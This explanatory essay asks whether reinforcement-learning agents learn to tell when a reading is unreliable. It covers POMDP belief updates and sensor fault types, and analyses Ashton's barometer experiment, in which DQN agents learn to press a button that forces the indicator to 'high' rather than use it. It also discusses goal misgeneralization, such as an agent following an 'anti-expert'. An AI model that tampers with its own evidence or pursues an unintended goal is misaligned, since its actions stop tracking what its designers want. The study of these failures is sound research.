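# Can reinforcement-learning agents learn when a measurement is unreliable?

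## What it means for an agent to trust a reading

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After the agent takes an action, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. A recycling robot, for example, might gain one point for each can it collects and lose three when its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to take actions that led to more reward, counting both immediate and later rewards. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does.

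An agent cannot directly observe much of what matters to it. A robot gets a voltage figure as a sign of how much charge is in its battery, and a language model that looks up a fact gets search results that may or may not contain it. A reading is an observation meant to indicate something the agent cannot see directly, and the hidden state is the fact behind it. Readings go wrong, often while looking normal. Whether training by reward teaches an agent to notice this and respond sensibly depends a good deal on what "notice" means and on how the reading goes wrong.

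### States and observations

The simplest model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process. The agent may be unsure what its actions will lead to, but it always sees the full current state, meaning everything about the present that bears on the future. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the model from operations research into artificial intelligence, using the example of a robot finding its way round an office building. A corridor sometimes looks to the robot like a corner, and a T-junction like an L-junction. The robot has to act on these unreliable observations, even though its reward depends on its actual location.

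A POMDP has six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. These four make up an ordinary Markov decision process. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after the agent takes action a and reaches state s′. O therefore specifies how reliable each reading is. If a gauge is right nine times in ten, O gives the correct reading a probability of 0.9.

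Kaelbling and colleagues call it naive to map the latest observation straight to an action, because such a memoryless policy does the same thing in every place that looks the same. They show what memory adds with the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, but if a wall blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three look-alike squares. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities that it is in squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Neither observation is very informative by itself, but after both the robot can be fairly sure that it is in square four.

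Those probabilities are the agent's belief, written b. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts where the agent will be after it acts, before it makes a new observation. O then gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If the belief is computed correctly, the agent can't earn more reward by also remembering its past actions and observations. A single best guess is not enough, because an agent that is lost may do better to ask for directions than to act on the most likely location.

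Kaelbling and colleagues were solving a planning problem, in which the agent starts with a complete and correct model of the world, including O. An agent in training usually isn't given O, so anything it learns about the reliability of its instruments has to come from its readings and rewards.

### What a gauge is worth

Take a robot that wants to get across a river. The bridge is either icy or dry, and an ice sensor shows one or the other. Crossing a dry bridge earns a reward of 1, and so does going round an icy one; the wrong choice earns nothing. Before the robot looks at the sensor, ice and no ice are equally likely. Let a be the sensor's accuracy, the chance that it is correct whatever the state of the bridge. When the sensor shows ice, Bayes' rule gives

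P(ice | sensor shows ice) = 0.5a ÷ (0.5a + 0.5(1 − a)) = a

If ice and a dry bridge are equally likely beforehand, the probability of ice after the sensor reports it equals the sensor's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.9, the robot should go round. At 0.5, the reading is worthless. At 0.1, the reading is as informative as at 0.9, but the bridge is very likely dry, so the robot should do the opposite of what the reading suggests and cross.

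A sensor can be wrong nearly all the time and still be reliable, in the sense that its readings depend strongly on the hidden state. Such a sensor is miscalibrated. Its readings are off in a regular way, so a user who knew the error could correct for it. The international vocabulary of measurement, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains, similarly distinguishes systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements and can be corrected once known, from random error, which varies unpredictably.

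An agent in training can learn the correction itself, because its reward depends on the actions it takes after a reading, not on the reading's label. If going round earns more reward whenever the sensor shows "dry", the policy will learn to go round whenever the sensor shows "dry". Training with a sensor of accuracy 0.1 is the same learning problem as training with one of accuracy 0.9, with the two labels swapped. An agent can therefore learn to compensate for an error that stays constant throughout training. This shows only that it can learn a fixed translation, not that it can tell a good reading from a bad one, because all its readings were equally good.

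When a sensor's reliability varies, its usefulness depends on whether the agent can recognize the changes. Suppose a loose connector swaps the sensor's two signals on half of all days, so that accuracy is 0.9 on some days and 0.1 on the others. The average accuracy is 0.5, so a robot that cannot tell the days apart learns nothing from the sensor. A robot that can tell them apart can reverse the readings on the swapped days and make the right choice nine times in ten every day.

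Recognizing a bad reading does not always increase reward, though. Suppose the sensor is 90% accurate on half the days and 50% accurate on the rest, and the chance of ice is still 50%. A robot that always follows the sensor is right 70% of the time, and so is a robot that knows which days are bad, because on those days it can only guess. Now suppose the chance of ice is 30%. A robot that can't tell which days are bad can be right at most 70% of the time. A robot that knows follows the sensor on good days, when it is right 90% of the time, and crosses on bad days, when it is right 70% of the time because most bridges are dry. It averages 80%. Noticing a bad reading earns reward only where the agent has a fallback, such as other evidence, a safer action or a way to check. Training in an environment without a fallback does not reward the skill, so an agent's failure to show it there is not necessarily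 a failure to learn.

### Four ways for a reading to fail

Engineers classify sensor faults in several ways. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts eight simulated faults into those of value, timing and availability. *Tureis* (2026), on fault tolerance in smart homes, separates sensors that shut down from sensors that keep running but send incorrect data. For an agent that has to act on the reading, it is more useful to distinguish four cases by what it would take to notice the fault.

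Random noise is error that changes unpredictably from one reading to the next. A single noisy reading looks like any other, so the noise shows up only when the agent compares several readings or checks a second instrument. Averaging those readings also reduces the noise, since independent errors tend to cancel out. If the noise level is constant, the agent doesn't need to detect it and can learn a fixed degree of reliance on the sensor. But *Tureis* defines its high-noise fault as unusually large variance over a limited period, so how much the agent should rely on the sensor changes from one period to the next.

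The backward ice sensor has a regular bias, and so does a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high. The survey *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) names two basic forms, an offset (a constant amount added to the true value) and a gain error (a wrong scale), and uses "drift" for a change in either over time. Drift is regular enough to correct for at any given moment, but the correction goes out of date, so a policy that learned the offset during training will keep applying the old correction after the offset has changed. Averaging does not remove any of these errors, because if a thousand readings are all three degrees too high, their average is too.

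In both outage and staleness, the agent stops receiving new measurements. A blank reading is easy to spot, but a stuck sensor is harder to detect because, as Windmann and colleagues point out, it can keep repeating its last valid reading, which still looks plausible. The agent can detect the fault by noticing that the value has stayed the same for longer than it should have. To do that, it needs a memory of earlier readings and some sense of how quickly the quantity normally changes, both of which a memoryless policy lacks.

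In the remaining case, the agent's own action sets the reading. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) tests this case with a simple barometer that is right 90% of the time until the agent presses a button that sets it to "high". After a press, the barometer always reads "high", whatever the pressure, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent's belief about the pressure unchanged. The barometer need not be broken for this to happen, since it is now responding to the agent instead of the weather. A POMDP can represent this because O depends on the action as well as the state, but the agent must remember its last action to recognize it. Fault benchmarks tend to omit this case. Windmann and colleagues, for example, inject faults into recorded histories and explicitly exclude closed-loop effects, in which the system's output feeds back into its own inputs.

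### Deferring, discounting and checking

An agent can respond to a doubtful reading in three ways. It can defer, which means acting on the reading at face value regardless of other evidence. It can discount, which means giving the reading less influence on its action when the reading is less reliable. Or it can check, which means taking an action to learn whether the reading is right, usually giving up some reward to do so.

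Deferring is often fine. With an even prior and a 0.9 sensor, the robot at the bridge can do no better. But on a warm afternoon, when the chance of ice is 0.05 before the robot looks, a reading of "ice" from the same sensor raises it only to about 0.32. A deferring robot still goes round, while one that weighs the evidence crosses, even though it considers the sensor as reliable as before. An agent that discounts goes further and adjusts the weight itself to the situation, giving a clean sensor more weight than one covered in mud. If the agent knows how large the errors are, it can calculate the ideal weight, which falls as the variance of the error rises.

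In a POMDP, any action may both change the world and provide information, so checking is not a separate kind of action. *Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) separates measuring from control. At each step, the agent chooses a control action and decides whether to measure, and each measurement reduces its reward.

All three differ from robustness, which means performing well when the inputs are faulty and is the property engineers most often test for. Windmann and colleagues measure it in models that forecast, for example, air pollution in Beijing or the output of a wind turbine from a 96-hour history of sensor values. They corrupt the history with one fault at a time, keep the target the same, and compare the squared error with the error on clean data. Models that performed best on clean data could degrade sharply under faults, and the most helpful training method depended on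 whether values were corrupted or missing. But a model can score well on this test without distinguishing reliable readings from faulty ones. A forecaster that ignored one of its sensors altogether would be unaffected when that sensor failed, but it would also gain nothing from the sensor while it worked.

Training under noise can produce the same result in an agent. If the ice sensor is bad on a random half of days and nothing marks the bad ones, the best policy gives its readings the same intermediate weight every day. The agent will look robust on bad days and somewhat cautious on good ones, but it will never have identified a particular reading as doubtful.

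### The test, and what it leaves open

We can tell these cases apart by holding the reading fixed, changing its reliability, and checking whether the action changes. Suppose the robot reads "ice" on two mornings that are alike except that on one of them its camera shows mud on the sensor. If it goes round when the sensor is clean, but crosses or stops to prod the surface when the sensor is muddy, its action depends on the reading's reliability. If it goes round both times, it is either deferring to the reading or has settled on a fixed weight.

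The simple form of the test has two requirements. First, the agent must have received something that bears on the reliability, whether the mud, the recent history, a second sensor or its own last action. A memoryless policy whose only input is the reading cannot pass, since the same reading always gives the same action (or the same odds of each action). Second, the two levels of reliability must lie on either side of a point where the best action changes. With an even prior, the robot should follow any sensor that is right more than half the time, so even an ideal agent would act identically at accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. With a prior of 0.3 for ice, the best action changes at an accuracy of 0.7, so comparing 0.9 with 0.6 becomes informative.

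A subtler problem arises when a cue gives information about both the hidden state and the instrument. Freezing fog may blind a camera, and it also makes ice more likely. A robot that becomes more cautious in fog might be discounting its camera, or it might have learned that ice is more likely in fog. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by changing the camera's reading from "dry" to "ice" in both clear weather and fog. If the robot is discounting the camera in fog, the change should shift its choices a good deal in clear weather and much less in fog.

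Passing the test reveals little about the agent's beliefs, because a policy that had learned only the association "mud, so ignore the sensor" would pass, and so would one that applied Bayes' rule in full. Testing combinations absent from training, such as a new base rate of ice or an intermediate level of accuracy, can separate the two. The Bayesian policy's choices should shift by about the right amount, and there is no reason to expect this from a policy that learned only the association. Even so, an action shows only which side of a threshold the agent is on. A robot that goes round the bridge may in effect put the chance of ice at 0.51 or at 0.99. If training punished falls heavily, it may go round at 0.1, even though it puts very little trust in the sensor's warning. The action depends on both the agent's beliefs and the stakes, so it is not enough on its own to separate them.

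Some evidence comes from examining what trained networks store in memory. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to estimate how much reward each action would bring. They did not train the networks to track probabilities. They used maze and hiking tasks whose rules they knew, so they could calculate the correct belief exactly in the mazes and approximately on the hikes. Then they measured the mutual information between the network's memory and that belief, which is how much knowing one narrows down the other. Over training, it rose for the parts of the belief that mattered for choosing well and fell for the parts that did not. Architectures that reached higher mutual information also tended to earn more reward.

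Measurements of mutual information show that a trained agent's memory can contain what Bayes' rule would compute, so it is reasonable to talk of belief in a trained agent, at least one with a memory, as more than a figure of speech. These measurements leave open whether a particular agent's policy uses that information as Bayes' rule would, and the result does not carry over to agents whose internals nobody has examined. For most agents the evidence is behavioural, and saying that one of them "believes" its sensor is faulty is then a claim about how its actions change when the sensor's reliability does.

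## The dog and the barometer: a reading the agent can spoil

Ashton, a computer scientist at University College London, built the puzzle of the barometer with a button to see whether off-the-shelf reinforcement-learning agents would make a familiar human mistake, tampering with an indicator instead of using it. A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk and has to decide whether to wear its coat. It can see the current weather through the window, but it needs to know the weather in the next period, when it will be outside. That depends on the current air pressure. High pressure brings sun with probability 0.9, and low pressure brings rain with probability 0.9. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that shows "high" or "low" and is right nine times in ten.

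In each period, the dog can leave with its coat, leave without it, wait, or press the button. Leaving ends the episode, which is one complete run through the problem. Waiting and pressing each lose the dog one point and move it to the next period. After a press, the barometer reads "high" in the next period whatever the pressure is. The points for the walk are as follows.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
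| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

Ashton ran two standard algorithms from the public library Stable-Baselines3 on this problem, using the default settings. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Both used neural networks with two layers of 64 units and no memory. The networks received the current barometer reading and weather, but not the dog's last action. Ashton trained each algorithm ten times with the pressure hidden and, for comparison, ten times with it visible. A2C trained for 20,000 episodes and DQN, which learns less from each episode, for 100,000. Ashton then scored the resulting strategies over 10,000 episodes.

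### What each strategy is worth

In the first experiment, the pressure in each period is equally likely to be high or low, regardless of what it was before. The current weather reflects the previous period's pressure, so it doesn't help the dog infer the current pressure.

Ashton reports average scores but doesn't derive the expected ones, which can be calculated from the probabilities and rewards above. Suppose the barometer reads "high" and nobody has touched it. The pressure is then high with probability 0.9, and the chance of sun on the walk is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Going out without a coat has an expected reward of 8 × 0.82 − 8 × 0.18 = 5.12. Similarly, wearing the coat on a "low" reading has an expected reward of 4 × 0.82 − 8 × 0.18 = 1.84. After a press, the reading carries no information, so sun and rain are equally likely and going out without a coat has an expected reward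 of 0.

A dog that waits until the barometer reads "high" waits once on average, so its average score is 5.12 − 1 = 4.12. A dog that presses whenever the barometer reads "low" earns 5.12 in the half of episodes that start with a "high" reading. In the other half, it loses a point for the press and then gets 0 on average from its walk, so its average score is (5.12 − 1) / 2 = 2.06.

| What the dog does on "low" | Expected score | Reported score | Who learned it, pressure hidden |
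|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for "high" | 4.12 | 4.15 | A2C, 10 runs of 10 |
| Goes out in its coat | 3.48 | none | nobody |
| Presses the button | 2.06 | 2.05 | DQN, 10 runs of 10 |

The match is close enough to confirm two details that the paper leaves open. The one-point penalty for staying in, which Ashton calls optional, must have been applied. The reported scores must also be plain sums of the rewards, without the discount of 0.95 per period that the dog is supposed to apply to later ones.

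So DQN, with five times as many episodes, learned a strategy half as good as A2C's and worse than simply dressing by the barometer. It did so every time. (The caption to Ashton's results table names dressing by the barometer as the optimal strategy that A2C found. This is a slip, since the text and the counts both give waiting.)

A2C's average is a second oddity in the runs with visible pressure. Waiting for high pressure should score 5.40 in these runs, and DQN's ten runs averaged 5.39. A2C's ten averaged 4.80. According to the table, seven of them waited and three chose the coat without waiting. If those three chose by the pressure, they should have scored 4.60 each, and the average over all ten should have been 5.16. Perhaps the two counts are reversed, which would give 4.84. Or perhaps the three runs chose the coat by the barometer, as Ashton's text says, even though they could see the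 pressure itself. That would give 4.82. We can't tell from the published numbers which explanation is right, but the second would be more interesting because it would mean that A2C sometimes settled on the worse of two instruments.

### When the weather becomes a second instrument

In the second experiment, the pressure persists from one period to the next with probability 0.75. Waiting for high pressure is less attractive because low pressure tends to last. The view from the window is now also evidence about the current pressure. Sunshine suggests that the pressure was high in the previous period, so it is probably still high. Taken alone, the weather indicates the current pressure correctly 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1).

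All ten A2C runs with hidden pressure learned to combine the barometer reading with the weather. The dog dresses by the barometer and leaves, unless the barometer reads "low" while the sun is shining. In that case it waits a period for fresh readings, which is a modest form of checking. The tables again show why this is sensible. When the barometer reads "low" in rain, the chance of low pressure is 0.95 and the coat is worth 2.36. When it reads "low" in sunshine, the chance is 0.79 and the coat is worth only 0.82, whereas waiting is worth about 2.06 even after the one-point penalty.

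Ashton reports an average score of 3.58 for these runs. The tables imply an average of about 3.69, and 3.48 for a dog that ignores the window, so this second instrument adds little to the score.

DQN did much worse, with an average of 0.87. In eight of its ten runs, it learned the same press-on-"low" strategy as before. In the other two, it learned to press unless the barometer read "high" and the sun was shining. This rule is slightly better (about 0.97 against 0.78) and looks like cross-checking, but a dog following it also presses when a genuine "high" coincides with rain. The dog then wipes out a reading that was probably right, when it could have walked out without its coat for an expected 3.77. Pressing on "low" does more harm here than in the first experiment because the pressure was probably low and has probably stayed low, so after making the barometer read "high", the dog more often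 than not walks out into the rain.

### Why DQN presses

These networks receive the same input whether a "high" reading is forced or real. DQN therefore has only one estimate for going out without a coat when the barometer reads "high", and that estimate averages over both cases.

How the average does damage depends on DQN's update rule. After each step, DQN moves its estimate for the action it took towards

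reward + 0.95 × (the highest estimate among the actions available at the next observation)

When the dog presses, the reward is −1 and the next observation is "high". DQN therefore credits the press with the average value of "high", which includes all the times the barometer read "high" because the pressure was high. The walk that follows the press goes badly half the time, but this lowers the shared average only a little, so the press's estimated value never reflects the full harm.

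Ashton offers a different explanation, or at least a different emphasis, as a hypothesis. DQN stores many past steps and learns from random batches of them, a technique called experience replay. The stored steps don't include the previous action, so good walks after unspoiled readings are mixed with disappointing walks after button presses. DQN is also off-policy, which means it learns about the best policy it can find while following a different one. Ashton suggests that it therefore credits policies that press the button with the success of policies that leave it alone. A2C learns only from steps taken under its current policy.

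But A2C doesn't see the previous action either. Ashton is surprised that it succeeds, and suggests that the current policy somehow encodes the history of actions. The way A2C judges actions offers a more mechanical explanation. It largely adds up the rewards that followed an action over several steps, and uses an estimate only for what comes after the recorded steps. An episode usually ends one step after a press, so a wet walk counts directly against the press. On average, pressing and then walking without a coat returns −1, while taking the coat would have returned 1.84. Comparing those returns favors the coat over pressing, even if the algorithm can't distinguish one "high" reading from another.

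The general theory behind the barometer example dates from 1994, when Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan published *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. They studied what happens to Q-learning, the method on which DQN builds, when several hidden states produce the same observation. When the agent can observe the full state, Q-learning converges to the same values however the agent behaves during learning, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. This guarantee fails when states are hidden. If the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns, the values converge to an average over the hidden states behind each observation, weighted by how often the policy visits them.

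Singh and colleagues also give an example with nearly the same structure as the barometer. Two observations both lead to a third, with no payoff on the way. A payoff of 2 reliably follows one of the first two but not the other. One-step learning gives them the same value because both lead to the same third observation. Averaging the payoffs of whole episodes gives the correct values.

Their result makes it possible to check the one-step explanation against the barometer with a short calculation, which Ashton does not do. Let q be the share of "high" readings in DQN's memory that follow a press. Going out without a coat on "high" then has an average value of 5.12 × (1 − q), and pressing on "low" looks better than the coat as long as

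−1 + 0.95 × 5.12 × (1 − q) > 1.84

which holds while q is below about 0.42.

The value of q depends on how the dog behaves. Early in training, it acts more or less at random. If it picks all four actions equally often, an average episode contains 0.5 "high" readings at the start, 0.25 after a wait and 0.5 after a press, so q is 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4. Pressing then looks slightly better than the coat (1.92 against 1.84). Once the dog presses on every "low", half of its "high" readings are forced and q moves towards 0.5, where a press looks worth only 1.43, less than the coat. If the dog switches to the coat, presses become rare, q falls, and pressing looks better again. On this account DQN should alternate between the two, yet all ten runs ended with pressing. Old random experience in the replay memory could have kept q low enough for pressing to stay ahead, but only if it supplied more than four-fifths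 of the stored "high" readings, and Ashton does not report the mix. Removing the discount raises the value of q at which the coat overtakes pressing, but only to about 0.45.

So the calculation does not establish why DQN pressed instead of putting on the coat, but it gives a much stronger explanation of why DQN never learned to wait. A press always leads to "high" and a wait leads there half the time, so in one-step terms pressing beats waiting whenever "high" looks better than "low", which is true for any q below 0.64. Random behaviour and constant pressing both keep q well below that. If a dog has learned to wait and presses only occasionally, q is close to zero, and the rare press looks better than waiting, at about 3.86 against 2.73. This kind of learning therefore cannot settle on the optimal strategy.

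Some evidence from other problems suggests that looking several steps ahead makes the difference. Sarsa(λ) is an on-policy relative of Q-learning that uses "eligibility traces" to pass credit for a reward back over several earlier steps. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Q-learning often performs poorly when states are hidden, while Sarsa(λ), which is geared more towards the total reward, often does very well. Because Sarsa(λ) is both on-policy and multi-step, this comparison doesn't show which property helps. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* provides stronger evidence for the multi-step explanation, reporting experiments in which Sarsa(λ) found the best deterministic memoryless policy on several standard problems. The traces appeared to be necessary for this, which suggests that being on-policy isn't enough.

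Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on the barometer or published a replication of Ashton's result. The test would take little compute. An on-policy learner that looks only one step ahead should fail if the one-step update causes the problem, and succeed if replay or off-policy learning does. A learner that replays old episodes but scores each action by the rewards that actually followed should succeed in the first case and fail in the second. Ten runs of each would probably be enough, given how uniform the original results were.

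### Adding memory, and knowing when to add it

Ashton did not give the dog a memory. The paper mentions two obvious extensions, a recurrent network and an input that includes previous observations and actions, but does not test either.

In the first experiment, letting the dog remember its last action would fully solve the problem. It would see "high after a press" and "high, untouched" as different observations, and earlier history would add no information because the pressure in each period is independent of the past. After a forced "high", the dog does best to wait for a real reading. That makes a press worth about 1.59, less than the coat and much less than waiting in the first place, so Q-learning would not favor pressing. In the second experiment, remembering the last action would not be enough, because the pressure persists and older readings also carry information about it.

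Ashton anticipates the complaint that this makes the puzzle a straw man, and replies that real applications nearly always have hidden variables and that an action's effects can last too long for any fixed length of history to capture. That seems right, but a designer who knew that the last action mattered could have included it. The more useful question is how a designer or an agent would find out that it matters.

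One answer uses the very disagreement that separates DQN from A2C. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, compare two estimates of how much reward will follow from the same observation. Both come from a family of methods called TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference. With λ = 0, the estimate uses one actual reward and then relies on the estimated value of the next observation. With λ = 1, it uses all the rewards that actually followed. Values in between blend the two, with the weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ on an estimate that looks n steps ahead. If the observation contains everything relevant about the past, all of these methods agree in the end. If it doesn't, they can settle on different answers. The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference:

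Λ = ‖Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂‖

where Q^λ is the table of values for every combination of observation and action, and the double bars stand for a weighted measure of distance.

This works rather well for the barometer, though Allen and colleagues use other examples. If a dog presses on every "low", the one-step method values a "low" reading at about 1.4, because the press leads to "high" and "high" is worth 2.56 on average. The actual rewards after "low" average −1. This large gap is a clear sign that "high" leaves out relevant information, and the agent can compute the gap from its own experience without knowing that pressure exists.

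If the dog waits and never presses the button, every "high" it sees is real, so both methods agree and the gap is zero. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy produces a gap in a given problem, almost every policy does. Here, a gap would appear if the waiting dog pressed the button once in a while.

The measure also has blind spots, one of which is harmless. If the barometer in the first experiment had no button, it would still be wrong one time in ten, but the λ-discrepancy would be zero because past readings would not help with that kind of error. The measure detects missing history, so it registers an unreliable instrument only if history would help the agent interpret it. A more awkward case is a problem that Allen and colleagues call Parity Check. The agent sees two colours in turn, then has to go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. It needs memory to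 do this, but the rewards are so symmetrical that every observation has an average value of zero, and the λ-discrepancy is zero under every policy. Adding almost any random one-bit memory breaks the symmetry and makes the λ-discrepancy nonzero.

An agent that detects the problem still needs to learn what to remember, so Allen and colleagues adjust its memory to make the gap smaller. On small textbook problems, where they could calculate the gap exactly, the resulting memories raised the reward that the agent went on to earn. For larger problems they used PPO, a widely used algorithm of the same broad type as A2C, with a recurrent network. They gave it two value estimates with different λ and penalized the difference between them during training. They tested this on a version of Pac-Man in which the agent has only short-range sensors, on the game Battleship, and on two sizes of RockSample,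 a task with noisy sensors in which the agent has to remember which rocks it has already sampled. Over 30 runs of each, the version with the penalty learned faster and ended with more reward than ordinary recurrent PPO on all four tasks. In the larger RockSample, agents trained without the penalty learned to head straight for the exit, which earns 10 points, and never improved on that.

These are good results for a training signal that needs no knowledge of the hidden state. They also show that a recurrent network won't necessarily learn what to remember, since the ordinary version had the same memory but used it less effectively. Agents with memory can learn to discount a bad sensor, as walking robots have, but having memory doesn't guarantee that they will.

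### Seeing "high" and making it "high"

The chance of sun is 0.82 if the dog finds the barometer at "high", but 0.5 if the dog makes it read "high". In the theory of causation, the second probability is written P(sun | do(high)), where "do" means that someone has set the variable from outside instead of observing it. Pressing the button cuts the link from air pressure to the barometer but doesn't change the link from air pressure to the weather.

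Confusing the two is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several ways this can happen, and Ashton places the barometer under the paper's causal variant. Another variant comes from noise, since selecting for high measurements also selects for errors that raise them. This affects the waiting dog, which goes out only on "high" readings. One in ten of those is wrong, so the dog averages 5.12 on its walks instead of the 6.40 it would get if the pressure were always high. The dog does best to accept this loss. Pressing the button is different because it gives up all the information and gains the dog nothing.

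Ashton's example also differs from the failures usually associated with Goodhart's law in AI, where an agent maximizes a badly chosen objective. The dog's reward is correct both before and after a press. This is why A2C could learn better from the same experience, and why a faulty reward is a harder problem.

A learned model of the world can contain the same error. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with an agent that walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. Suppose the agent has learned to hug teddies and run from grizzlies. Its records are then used to train a model that predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone, without including which bear the agent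 met. In the records, "visit the forest, then hug" nearly always ends with a reward of 1, so the model predicts 1. The true average for an agent that decides in advance to hug is 0.25. If the agent can instead stay at home for a reward of 0.6, it should, because even the best behaviour in the forest averages only 0.5, but an agent that plans with the model will go to the forest because the model predicts 1 for hugging.

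In the forest, the missing fact (which bear) influenced the action, whereas in the dog's house the missing fact was an earlier action that changed what the reading meant. In both problems, the learned average depends on how the agent behaved while collecting the data, and it goes wrong when the agent uses it to evaluate different behavior. More data of the same kind wouldn't help in either case.

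Rezende and colleagues propose adding to the model a variable that lies between observation and action, such as the probabilities the policy assigns to each action. This is possible because the designers of an artificial agent can inspect every step on that path. With that variable included, the action carries no further information about which bear was there, and the model can predict correctly for policies other than the one that produced the data. For the dog, a record of whether it pressed is enough.

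### Does the dog trust its barometer?

Ashton's experiment does not provide enough evidence to say that DQN's dog trusts a reading it has itself falsified. It does not establish that acting on the forced "high" means the dog believes it, that the reading is bad, or that training has therefore failed to teach the dog to doubt a bad instrument.

In the first experiment, a walk without a coat after a press gives an average reward of 0, while a walk with one gives −2, because a coat in the sun is so unpleasant. Leaving the coat at home is the better choice whenever the chance of high pressure exceeds about 0.41. A dog that knew the forced reading was worthless, but had to go out at once, would therefore also leave it at home. The press is stronger evidence of a mistake than the walk, because it loses a point and makes sense only if a "high" reading improves the walk. Even so, the mistake shows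 up as a wrong value for an action, and the experiment does not reveal whether a belief about the pressure lies behind it.

DQN also doesn't give "high" full credit. With 40 to 50% of its "high" readings forced, it would value going out on "high" at between 2.56 and 3.07, whereas going out is worth 5.12 on an untouched reading and 0 on a forced one. If this is trust, DQN has too little in untouched readings and too much in forced ones, as one would expect from a single fixed weight on both kinds.

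To say that the agent failed to doubt the reading also assumes that it had grounds for doubt, and in the first experiment it had none. After a press, the network's input is a "high" reading and a weather report that is irrelevant to the current pressure. The input might be exactly the same without a press, so a memoryless policy has to treat the two cases alike. At most, it can randomize its actions. Singh and colleagues show that a memoryless policy that picks its actions at random can do far better than any that always picks the same action for a given input. Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, pursue such policies as an alternative to memory-based methods, which they call notoriously expensive. Randomizing would not help the dog, however, because it already has an excellent memoryless strategy, which is to leave the button alone.

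After the dog presses the button, the barometer reads "high" in every case, so there is no regular error to correct, as there would be if the barometer were miscalibrated. The dog has to learn how pressing the button affects the reading.

The same reasoning makes A2C's result somewhat less impressive. Its dog scores well because it never presses the button, so it never gets a forced reading after training. Suppose a cat in the same house leans on the button, so that half of all readings are forced to "high" regardless of the pressure. The A2C dog from the first experiment has the same inputs as the DQN dog and also responds to "high" by going out without its coat, so its average would fall from 4.12 to about 1.37.

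## Cues that were always right in training

The A2C dog cannot tell a forced "high" from a real one because it has no memory and cannot see the cat. But an agent with a good memory and plenty of evidence that a reading is wrong can fail in much the same way if the reading was never wrong during training.

Suppose the ice sensor at the bridge never fails in training. One policy goes round whenever the sensor shows ice. Another also looks at the road, and goes round whenever the evidence as a whole points to ice. Both make the same choice on every training day, so they earn the same reward. They choose differently only when the sensor fails, and by then the agent has learned one or the other for reasons unrelated to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well in training and behave differently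 afterwards. Which one the agent learns depends on random effects, such as the network's starting values, and on the learner's inductive biases, which make some solutions easier to reach than others.

The first step of this argument can be made more exact. If the cue is wrong in a share ε of training situations, and following it in those situations loses L on average, then

reward gained by not simply following the cue = ε × L

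This is zero when the cue never fails. It is also zero when the cue fails but following it doesn't reduce the reward, a case that matters for language models.

### Following an anti-expert

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an agent in a simulated landscape with obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent gains a point for visiting the next sphere in the correct order and loses one for visiting a wrong sphere. It has to discover the order, which changes from episode to episode. With five spheres, a random guess at the order has a one in twelve chance of being right, so the agent scores better by following a scripted expert bot that visits the spheres in the correct order. The bot came and went during training. The agent learned to follow it, remember the route and continue after the bot had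 gone.

Shah and colleagues replaced this agent's expert with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it, kept losing points, and did far worse than random moves would have. Training was over, so the penalties could not change the network. But the agent received its latest reward as an observation and had a memory to track it, so unlike the dog, it had what it needed to detect the problem. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them towards an unintended goal, even though its training reward was correct. The term describes behaviour and does not require the network to represent a goal.

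The agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, and may even have learned the wrong response to penalties as a result. If the expert bot is always right, an agent that loses a point while following it has made its own mistake, such as touching the wrong sphere on the way past, and the best response is to resume following the bot.

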